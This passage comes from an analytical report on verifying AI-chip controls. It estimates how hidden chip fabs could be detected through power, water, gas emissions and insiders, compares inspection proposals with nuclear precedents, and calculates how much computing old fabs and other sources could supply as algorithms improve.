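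A register of a few thousand lithography machines is plausible. Large fabs know which machines they own, and governments could require dealers to report each sale. But it would be hard to find machines that had changed hands several times before the register began. The maker may have stopped supporting an old stepper years ago, so the owner has no regular contact with the maker that would reveal its location. Independent engineers can repair many of these machines with parts from others of the same model.

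The House Select Committee's proposal would greatly expand the controls but still not cover most of these machines. It would require a licence for any machine that handles 300 mm wafers, and for other machines that China cannot easily replace. This limit is reasonable for AI processors, because modern fabs make them on 300 mm wafers and depend on regular service. But a 200 mm fab with 350 nm steppers could still make controllers without the mandated check. To prevent this, a government would have to track machines that other countries' factories have been buying and reselling since the 1990s.

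## Signs by which a hidden fab could be detected

A clandestine operator may be able to buy machines without leaving a record, but the fab still needs power, water, chemicals and staff. These leave industrial signatures, outward signs of production that a regulator could look for. How much a regulator could learn from them depends mainly on the size of the fab.

### What fabs of different sizes use

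TSMC's first Arizona fab, an example of an advanced plant, needs about 200 megawatts (MW) of electricity and, before recycling, 4.7 million US gallons (about 18 million litres) of water a day. TSMC planned for it to make about 20,000 wafers a month. Construction began in 2021, with more than 12,000 construction workers on the site at one point, and production began in late 2024. The gas company Linde planned to spend about $600 million on a plant to supply the fab.

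Micron expects its four planned memory fabs at Clay, New York, to use about 16 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year and up to 48 million gallons of water a day. On average, each fab would draw about 460 MW and use up to about 45 million litres of water a day.

Older fabs use much less. Around 2000, memory makers used roughly 1.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity, 20 litres of water and 440 grams of bulk gases, mostly nitrogen, for each square centimetre of wafer. A fab that processes 30,000 wafers of 200 mm a month would then use

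30,000 × 314 cm² × 1.5 kWh ≈ 14 million kWh a month, or about 20 MW.

At the other extreme, a student workshop like Carnegie Mellon's Hacker Fab uses a thousandth as much electricity as the older fab, if its furnace, pumps and ventilation draw an average of 20 kilowatts.

The table combines these figures with rough estimates. The gas and chemical figures for the advanced fab are probably too low, because they are based on use per square centimetre in 2000, and advanced chips take more steps.

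| | Laboratory | Older 200 mm fab | Advanced 300 mm fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | a few small wafers a week | 30,000 wafers a month | 20,000 wafers a month or more |
| Cleanroom | about 56 m² | about 10,000 m² | up to about 56,000 m² |
| Electricity | 0.02 MW | 20 MW | 200 to 460 MW |
| Water per day | under 1,000 litres | 6 million litres | 18 to 45 million litres |
| Bulk gases | a few cylinders a month | 140 tonnes a day | at least 200 tonnes a day |
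| Chemicals, most of which become waste | a few litres a week | 14 tonnes a day | at least 20 tonnes a day |
| Staff | 2 to 10 | several hundred | about 2,000 |
| Construction | refitting a room | one to two years | three to four years |

### Who could notice

Different people would see different signs, and nearly every sign has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Who could observe it | What looks the same |
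|---|---|---|
| Construction, cooling equipment, gas tanks | satellites | display, battery and drug factories |
| Heavy electricity use day and night | utilities | data centres, cold stores, cryptocurrency mines |
| Large water intake, ultrapure water plant | water companies, inspectors | drug factories, power stations |
| Fluoride in wastewater and sludge | environmental inspectors | glass etching, solar-cell and metal factories |
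| Silane and fluorinated gases | gas suppliers, customs | display and solar-cell factories |
| Machines, spare parts and blank wafers | toolmakers, customs | lawful fabs and research laboratories |
| Specialist staff | insiders, intelligence agencies | any chip company |

The best figures on satellite detection are for data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

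Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 m² and needs large cooling towers, which are rare on small buildings. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW data centre can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket.

These results don't transfer directly to fabs. A 20 MW fab spreads its machines over a much larger building, where cooling towers look ordinary. Satellite images would show the building, but an analyst might take it for a display factory. An advanced fab is harder to mistake for something else because it is large and takes a long time to build.

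Utilities would also find an advanced fab much more easily than a laboratory. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that 6 MW is about what 5,500 American homes use. At that rate, TSMC's 200 MW equals the use of about 180,000 homes, and the laboratory's 20 kW equals that of 18. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that millions of ordinary business customers each have a load similar to even a steady 100 kW.

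If a search wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites and 5,000 sites use enough electricity to be an advanced fab, inspectors would have to visit about 50 of them. If a million sites could hide a laboratory, inspectors would have to visit about 10,000. Many laboratories also use too little electricity to be on a list of sites selected by power use.

### Fluorinated gases in the air

Fabs use nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) to clean deposition chambers. A plasma breaks it apart, and the fluorine turns silicon residue into a gas that pumps can remove. Fabs use carbon tetrafluoride (CF4) mainly for etching. They destroy most of the leftover NF3 and CF4, but some escapes. Over a century, a tonne of NF3 warms the climate about 17,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of CF4 about 7,000 times as much, so climate scientists already measure both.

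Atmospheric scientists can attribute some emissions to the chip industry. Aluminium smelters and fabs both emit CF4, but the ratio of CF4 to a related gas, hexafluoroethane, differs between them. Researchers used this ratio and data from a global network of measuring stations to estimate each industry's share, and found that chipmakers had probably released more of these gases between 1990 and 2010 than official inventories showed. Researchers with a station on the island of Jeju estimated that South Korea emitted about 600 tonnes of NF3 a year in the mid-2010s, give or take 70.

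Estimates for an industry or a country are too coarse to find a single fab. The world released about 1,200 tonnes of NF3 in 2011. For the hidden fab in the earlier example, which used 1,000 of the world's wafers a month, or one in 9,000, the proportional share would be

1,200 tonnes / 9,000 ≈ 0.13 tonnes a year,

about 500 times smaller than the uncertainty in the South Korean estimate. A 20,000-wafer fab would emit about 2.7 tonnes, still far below that uncertainty. If it did not treat its exhaust it might release ten or twenty times as much, which could begin to show up at a nearby station. But display factories also emit NF3, so the gas alone would not prove that anyone was making chips.

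Sampling near a suspected fab would work better, so a tip about the location makes the search much easier. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) describes the problem of finding a nuclear plant without such a tip. Inspectors have to sample a wide region and use models of wind and water to trace any chemicals to their source. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) studied this kind of wide-area sampling in the 1990s and judged it too expensive.

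### People who know

Many such tips come from people. Suppose that each employee has a 0.1% chance per year of giving inspectors a credible report, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.999ⁿᵗ

for n employees over t years. Over three years, this gives 1.5% for a laboratory with five people, 78% for a fab with 500 and more than 99% for a fab with 2,000.

The 0.1% is an assumption, and employees don't decide independently whether to report, because a government can intimidate all of them at once. Beri and Baker (2026) found that employers retaliated in 57% to 67% of the whistleblowing cases they studied. Only 13% of the whistleblowers reported anonymously. A secret state fab would presumably punish whistleblowers more severely and tell most workers very little about what the chips were for. Even so, people talked about China's secret EUV laboratory, and competitors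 noticed the fabs that Huawei had reportedly registered under other names.

Inspectors could also look for specialists who disappear from their usual jobs. The 2025 edition of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication. Such tracking could reveal an attempt to build an advanced fab, but it would not help find student-built fabs, whose operators need not be experts.

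### Proposals for inspecting chip production

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six would track chip production, but only three would send inspectors into fabs. In one of those three, a 2024 survey by Wasil and colleagues, inspectors would estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines. They would also examine some of the chips, perhaps halfway through production, to check for the required mechanisms.

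A random sample can detect a missing check quite reliably. If a share f of the chips lack it, the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of a fab's chips are of the kind inspectors are looking for, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But this works only if the fab shows inspectors everything it makes. If a fab that processes 40,000 wafers a month secretly processes 100 more, its output rises by only 0.25%, too little to notice from its electricity bill. To detect this, inspectors would have to count blank wafers as they arrive and account for every wafer that leaves or breaks.

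Continuous monitoring of a declared factory has a Cold War precedent. According to AMC Insights (2026), thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Watching a fab's gate would be less effective, because one portable box of 25 wafers can hold about 2,000 large AI dies. Inspectors would need cameras and wafer counts inside the building.

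Inspectors would also need to know that they had seen the whole building. The IAEA checks nuclear plants against their plans, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests similar checks for hidden rooms in data centres. The method should also work for fabs, because an undeclared production line would need its own air, gas and waste pipes.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is another of the three proposals that include fab inspections. It deals mostly with checking what AI chips compute, and concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre computing within about five years if they made a serious effort. Harack and colleagues expect satellites and spying to reveal another state's activities in broad terms, such as its investment in power infrastructure, but not in detail. If they are right, a state could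 probably find another state's advanced fab without that state's cooperation, but would need cooperation to check what the fab made.

The remaining proposal is Scher and Thiergart's report, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to focus on tracking chips from the factory onwards, because hidden data centres are hard to find and fewer than 20 fabs make the most advanced AI chips. They expect that tracking critical components such as EUV machines could probably prevent covert production "for years." MIRI's *Summary*, from March 2026, repeats the advice to track chips and secure their narrow supply chain.

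MIRI's treaty work also assumes that the supply chain is fairly easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let chip production continue under monitoring, which could include cameras and spot checks. An alternative would be to stop making new AI chips. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that a fab was closed or making other kinds of chip, but society would lose the benefits of the new chips.

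### Doubts about the proposals

MIRI's argument is convincing for the most advanced AI processors, which need EUV machines and specialised memory from a handful of suppliers. It is weaker for China's less advanced processors. MIRI's researchers suggest recognising AI chips partly by their high-bandwidth memory, but about half of Huawei's expected 2026 output uses slower memory. The argument hardly applies to controllers, because hundreds of fabs around the world can make them.

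Koopmanschap and Barten also think that nobody can build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today. They expect this to change if dangerous AI systems come to need less computing, and regulators would then have to worry about smaller and simpler fabs. They argue that hidden data centres would become impossible to find before that happened, since a data centre is smaller than the fab that supplies it. But their analysis covers only specialised AI chips. An unregulated controller can go straight into a pump or a DNA synthesiser, so there would be no data centre to find.

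Scher and Thiergart write that a superintelligent AI might invent a way of making advanced chips that bypasses the monitored supply chain. They consider it futile to design safeguards against that now.

Political limits on inspection may matter sooner than technical ones. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Daley argues that better monitoring also allows better spying, so the inspected side restricts access, which leaves more doubt and leads the other side to demand more access. In a fab, inspectors who could see every machine setting might learn recipes that took years to develop.

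None of these proposals appears to estimate the odds of finding a hidden fab. The nearest published number is for existing AI chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose plan for an American-Chinese agreement appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of them, mainly through customer records and by finding giant data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so the other 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips.

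That estimate covers chips from known factories with known customers, whereas a hidden fab and its customers would be unknown. *Additional research for plan a* also reports that the group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

### Hidden uranium plants as a benchmark

Governments have decades of experience looking for secret uranium enrichment plants, which can produce material for nuclear weapons. Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow are the best-known cases.

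Iran began building the Natanz plant around 2001. An exiled opposition group revealed it publicly in August 2002, and IAEA inspectors first visited in February 2003, while Iran was still building the main underground halls. Iran argued that its agreement with the IAEA did not yet require it to declare the plant.

Fordow took longer to become public knowledge. By about 2007, Iran was building it in tunnels under a mountain near Qom. Western intelligence agencies were already watching the site when Iran reported it to the IAEA in September 2009, apparently because Iran had learned that they knew about it. The American, British and French leaders announced the discovery four days later. Inspectors who arrived in October found no centrifuges installed, and enrichment began about two years later.

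The world therefore learned of both plants within about one to three years of the start of construction, and before either had produced enriched uranium. If a hidden advanced fab took as long to find, it would probably be found before it made many chips, because such a fab takes three to four years to build. It would also be easier to find than a centrifuge plant because it uses far more electricity. A centrifuge plant that produces enough uranium for one bomb a year may draw only about 100 kilowatts, roughly 1/2,000 of what TSMC's Arizona fab draws.

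A hidden fab is also harder to identify than a hidden enrichment plant. Enrichment can release traces of uranium, which inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces and which show what a plant has been doing, sometimes long afterwards. The chemicals from a fab, by contrast, are the same whether or not its chips contain the mandated check. A hidden fab can also resemble hundreds of lawful ones, whereas few countries enrich uranium. More than 135 states have signed an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access to search for undeclared nuclear work, and no chip inspector has comparable rights.

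Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because a fab can number and count individual wafers. Inspectors have to weigh and analyse uranium in bulk, so small measurement errors can add up to a worrying amount of material.

The discoveries of Natanz and Fordow may also make hidden plants seem easier to find than they are, since plants that nobody found are missing from the record. Inspectors missed an entire Iraqi weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had built calutrons, which separate uranium with large magnets and use much more electricity than centrifuges. According to the National Academies, it chose this inefficient method because the knowledge and technology were available. A chip inspector who looked only for EUV machines could similarly overlook a fab full of 350 nm steppers.

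## How much computing each source could supply

If inspectors overlook an old fab, how much that matters depends on what its chips can do. Operations per second and energy per operation are useful for comparing the sources because both measures apply to pump controllers as well as AI processors.

### The sources on one scale

A convenient unit is Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip from 2022. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. That figure carries an asterisk because it applies only when the chip can skip half of the numbers as zeros. For ordinary data, Lockwood lists 989 trillion. The chip draws up to 700 W, so each operation takes

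700 W / 989 trillion per second ≈ 0.7 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule).

The G80, Nvidia's graphics chip from November 2006, can represent older commercial fabs. It has 681 million transistors on 484 mm² and comes from a 90 nm process, according to TechPowerUp's *GeForce 8800 GTX*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Geforce 8800 GTX and GTS* lists 128 small processors running at 1,350 MHz. If each does one multiplication and one addition per tick, the chip performs

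128 × 2 × 1.35 billion = 345.6 billion operations per second.

hw-museum.cz's *Asus GeForce 8800 GTX* gives 518 billion, which matches three operations per tick instead of two. The lower figure is the safer one, since few programs could use the third.

| Source | Transistors per chip | Working chips per year | Operations per second per chip | Energy per operation | A year's output in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
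| Garage (Zeloof's Z2) | 100 | about 50 | none | none | 0 |
| Campus fab (Fudan's processor) | 5,900 | a few | about 30 | not estimated | almost 0 |
| Shuttle (one full wafer.space slot) | 1.6 million | 820 | 50 million | 1,000 pJ | 0.00004 |
| Salvaged microcontrollers (one worker) | about 5 million | 8,000 | 72 million | 1,400 pJ | 0.0006 |
| FPGA cards ($1 million worth) | tens of billions | 125 | 5.3 trillion | 36 pJ | 0.7 |
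| Older commercial fab (G80) | 681 million | 7.9 million | 346 billion | 450 pJ | 2,800 |
| Advanced state fabs (China, 2026) | up to 90 billion | 1.5 million | about 580 trillion | about 2 pJ | 880,000 |

Several entries are based on assumptions. The garage makes one batch of 15 chips a week, and one chip in each batch works. The shuttle chip holds a simple processor running at 50 MHz, and it and the microcontroller each do one integer operation per clock cycle. The older fab processes 30,000 wafers of 200 mm a month, each with room for 44 G80 dies, half of which work. The energy figures for the shuttle chip, the microcontroller and the Chinese chips are rough estimates, as is the microcontroller's transistor count.

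It takes about 14 million of these microcontrollers to match one H100:

989 trillion / 72 million ≈ 14 million.

Even this estimate is generous, because the microcontroller has no circuits for floating-point arithmetic. If its software needs 50 ticks for each floating-point operation, matching one H100 would take about 690 million microcontrollers. If people recovered one in a thousand microcontrollers from old devices, they would have 300 million, which together would do less than half the work of a single H100.

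### Controlling a device

Controlling a device takes one microcontroller and little arithmetic. The flight controller in the Orlan-10 drone might correct the drone's course 1,000 times a second, using several thousand operations each time. That is a few million operations per second, a small fraction of what its 72 MHz chip can do.

The relevant measure for this job is the number of working chips. At a yield of 90%, the older fab could make about 970 million 10 mm² controllers a year, or roughly one for every 30 shipped worldwide. A single shuttle order would supply a small workshop with controllers for years.

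### Running a trained model

Memory speed limits an H100 or an old graphics card in the same way it limits an FPGA card. The 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4 GB at four bits per parameter, so an H100 that reads 3.35 TB per second could produce at most about 840 tokens per second for one user.

A graphics card from 2006 has only 768 MB of memory, so the model needs six of them. Each card reads 86.4 GB per second, according to *NVIDIA GeForce 8800 GTX Graphics Card*. If the cards take turns, reading the model takes

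4 GB / 86.4 GB per second ≈ 46 milliseconds per token.

The arithmetic, about 16 billion operations, also takes 46 milliseconds at full speed. If the cards read and calculate at the same time, they could produce about 21 tokens per second. At 35% of that speed they would produce seven or eight per second, which is roughly as fast as people read. A 90 nm fab could therefore supply processors for running a small language model, provided someone else supplied the memory.

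The memory is a serious condition. Ordinary memory chips store each bit as a charge in a tiny, deep capacitor, which a standard logic process cannot make, so they come from specialised fabs. A logic fab can build another kind of memory with six transistors per bit. Holding 4 GB this way takes

32 billion bits × 6 = 192 billion transistors,

or about 280 chips with as many transistors as a G80. That is only five wafers' worth, and memory cells pack more tightly than most logic, so the real number would be lower. An operator could thus run a model without any outside memory, but would have to wire together a few hundred large chips. Doing the same with shuttle chips would take about 120,000 of them.

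A single microcontroller could in principle run the model from a memory card. If the card delivers 10 MB per second, reading the 4 GB needed for each token takes 400 seconds, and a 500-token answer would take more than two days. That is too slow for most purposes, so the definition of the job should include speed.

### Training a model

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out. Suppose a developer wants to do that much computing in one year, or 31.5 million seconds, and the chips average 35% of their peak speed because they often wait for data. One H100 then does

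989.4 trillion × 0.35 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.09 × 10²² FLOP,

so the developer needs about 920 of them. A G80 does about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in the same year, so the job takes about 2.6 million G80s. At 155 W per card, these draw about 0.41 gigawatts (GW), twice as much as TSMC's first Arizona fab.

About 115 G80 dies fit on a 300 mm wafer. At a yield of 50%, the fab has to process

2.62 million / 57.5 ≈ 46,000 wafers.

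The older fab in the table would need about four months, because it uses smaller wafers. The result depends heavily on yield. For a die of this size, a 50% yield means about 0.14 fatal defects per square centimetre. At one fatal defect per square centimetre, fewer than one die in 100 would work, and the job would take 2.9 million wafers.

The largest training run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited that estimate as the largest in September 2025. Newer models have probably passed it, because frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, but companies rarely publish their totals. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model.

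| Chip | Number for 10²⁵ FLOP | Power | Number for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 920 | 0.64 MW | 46,000 | 32 MW |
| V80 FPGA card | 170,000 | 32 MW | 8.5 million | 1.6 GW |
| G80 graphics card | 2.6 million | 0.41 GW | 130 million | 20 GW |
| 72 MHz microcontroller | 630 billion | 63 GW | 31 trillion | 3,100 GW |

The power figures leave out cooling and networking. The microcontroller figures assume 50 clock cycles per operation and 0.1 W per chip. Even the smaller run would take about twice as many microcontrollers as manufacturers shipped from 2016 to 2025.

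A training run on the scale of Grok 4 would need about 6 million 200 mm wafers of G80s, which is most of what the world's 200 mm fabs produce in a month. Finishing in nine months instead of twelve would take a third more chips, and Epoch AI finds economic reasons to keep training runs under about nine months.

### Why old chips fall behind

Old fabs can make enough logic. The 2.6 million G80s contain about 1,800 trillion transistors, 24 times as many as the 920 H100s, which have 80 billion each according to PNY's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Even a shuttle order holds a useful amount of logic. If an 8-bit multiplier with its adder takes 1,000 gates, 820 chips could together do about 33 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about a sixtieth of one H100's rate in a similar format, but they would have almost no memory.

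Energy is a much bigger problem. A G80 uses about 630 times as much energy per operation as an H100, partly because the two figures are for different kinds of arithmetic. When an H100 does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, as the G80 does, it performs 66.9 trillion operations per second at about 10 pJ each, and the G80 uses 43 times as much energy per operation. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to its capacitance and to the square of the voltage, and newer processes reduce both. Goto (2008), in *G80(GeForce 8800) Die Layout*, gives 1.3 V for a faster version of the chip, while modern processors run at well under 1 V.

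The remaining factor of 15 comes from the H100's matrix units, which work with fewer digits and use each number in many multiplications before fetching another. This advantage comes from design, and a modern designer could put matrix units on a 90 nm chip. If they brought the full 15-fold gain, the smaller training run would need about 180,000 chips, 27 MW and 3,100 wafers. That is a best case, because matrix units and the on-chip memory that feeds them take up space. Still, a state that designed new chips for an old fab would find the job easier than the G80 figures imply.

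The main memory problems are the number of chips needed and the small capacity of each card. Each G80 card uses 12 memory chips, so 2.6 million cards would need about 31 million. Each card also holds less than a hundredth as much data as an H100. Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 1.6 TB of memory if the developer stores 16 bytes per parameter, which would fit in 20 H100s or about 2,100 G80s. The G80's memory is fast enough for its processor, since the card can read 0.25 bytes per operation, about 70 times as many as an H100.

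All these cards have to exchange data. A G80's connection to its host computer carries about 4 GB per second, compared with 450 GB per second in each direction between H100s. Relative to its arithmetic speed, the old card again has the better connection. The difficulty is the number of connections. Even with eight cards in each server, the developer would need about 330,000 servers, joined by cables and network switches. Sending data through them takes more time and energy than moving it a few millimetres within a large chip.

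With so many cards, failures would also be frequent. If a card lasts five years on average, 2.6 million cards would produce about 1,400 failures a day, or about one a minute. A cluster of 920 H100s with the same failure rate would have one every two days. Each G80 failure could stop the roughly 2,100 G80s that share a copy of the model until the operator replaced the card or switched to a spare.

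### If training needs less computing

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing, so these requirements will fall. If the need shrinks by a factor of g each year, a total reduction by a factor of R takes

ln(R) / ln(g) years.

A 100-fold reduction would cut the smaller run to about 26,000 G80s, 460 wafers and 4 MW. The satellite search described in the previous section missed every site below 10 MW, so a data centre of that size could easily escape it. Grok 4's run would need a 5,000-fold reduction to reach the same size.

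Estimates of g vary widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b.

Here k measures how much more computing helps, and b rises as algorithms and data improve. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of

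exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

Their range runs from 1 to 50, mainly because k differs between the three families.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given score falls as newer models appear. The median of his trend lines gave a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. His overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A commenter objected that the detailed results ranged from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold, and that later models are more likely to be tuned to do well on benchmarks. Yet the commenter's own forecast for one capability level implied a 13-fold reduction in a year.

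Controlled experiments give much lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the public recipes and data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model and found a 1.57-fold gain per year. Better data contributed more than better model designs. The study leaves out later training stages, such as reinforcement learning, which have driven much of the recent progress.

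Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) suggest in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the disagreement arises partly because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. They compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with older networks called LSTMs, and found that the transformers' advantage grew with compute. For 2012 to 2023, they found a total gain of less than 100-fold at small scales, but 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, when they extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets. The extrapolation is bold because their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters.

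Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this work and gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

| Estimate | Annual reduction | Time for 100-fold | Time for 5,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 10 years | 19 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 6 years | 11 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.6 years | 4.8 years |
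| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 years | 3.7 years |
| Scher | 20-fold | 1.5 years | 2.8 years |

For an older fab, the faster estimates are probably more relevant than Patel and Han's, because its operator would be catching up with others and could copy their published methods. The operator might also train on the answers of a larger model, a technique called distillation. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, distillation kept 97% of a language model's capabilities using 3% of the original training compute. Distillation requires access to the larger model, so companies could slow the operator by restricting what users may collect.

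The finding that small developers gain less also hardly applies to an older fab, because even 26,000 G80s would do 10²³ FLOP in a year, more than the 2023 budget that Gundlach and colleagues used. It does apply to a hobbyist with one card, which would do 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a year, within the range Patel and Han tested.

Part of the reduction has already happened. Leading models have used about 10²⁵ FLOP or more since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls roughly threefold to fourfold a year. Threefold a year over three and a half years is a 47-fold reduction, so a model with GPT-4's abilities would need about 56,000 G80s. At 1.57-fold a year, it would still need about 540,000. An older commercial fab could make either quantity within a month, so it may already be able to supply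 the processors for a model that matches the best of early 2023.

Matching the newest models is harder, because their developers benefit from better algorithms too and also add hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. An older fab with constant output would therefore fall further behind the frontier every year, even as its chips became able to train models that had once been the best in the world.

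A regulator concerned about one capability, such as help with designing a virus, cannot rely on a fixed compute limit. The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's threshold when necessary as algorithms and hardware improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the amount of monitored compute has to grow over time or be large from the start. Lowering the limit brings in more and smaller data centres, which quickly become hard to find, as the 4 MW cluster of G80s shows.

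### What the sources have in common

Any source that can do more than control a device needs a lot of memory, whether it is an FPGA card, a batch of 90 nm processors or Huawei's Ascend chips. A few specialised manufacturers make nearly all of that memory, so they are a useful place to look for unregulated AI hardware. However, an operator who only wants to run a small model could use second-hand memory or build memory from transistors.

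The sources differ most in how far they can scale. A shuttle customer can order more slots and a salvager can hire more workers, but neither would come close to the computing power of one H100 at any plausible scale. Buying FPGA cards adds computing power faster, but enough cards for the 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost about $1.4 billion. Only commercial-scale fabs can supply training hardware in bulk. An old fab uses simpler machines, but its chips cost much more to power. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity costs about $280 million for the 2.6 million G80s and about $450,000 for the H100s.
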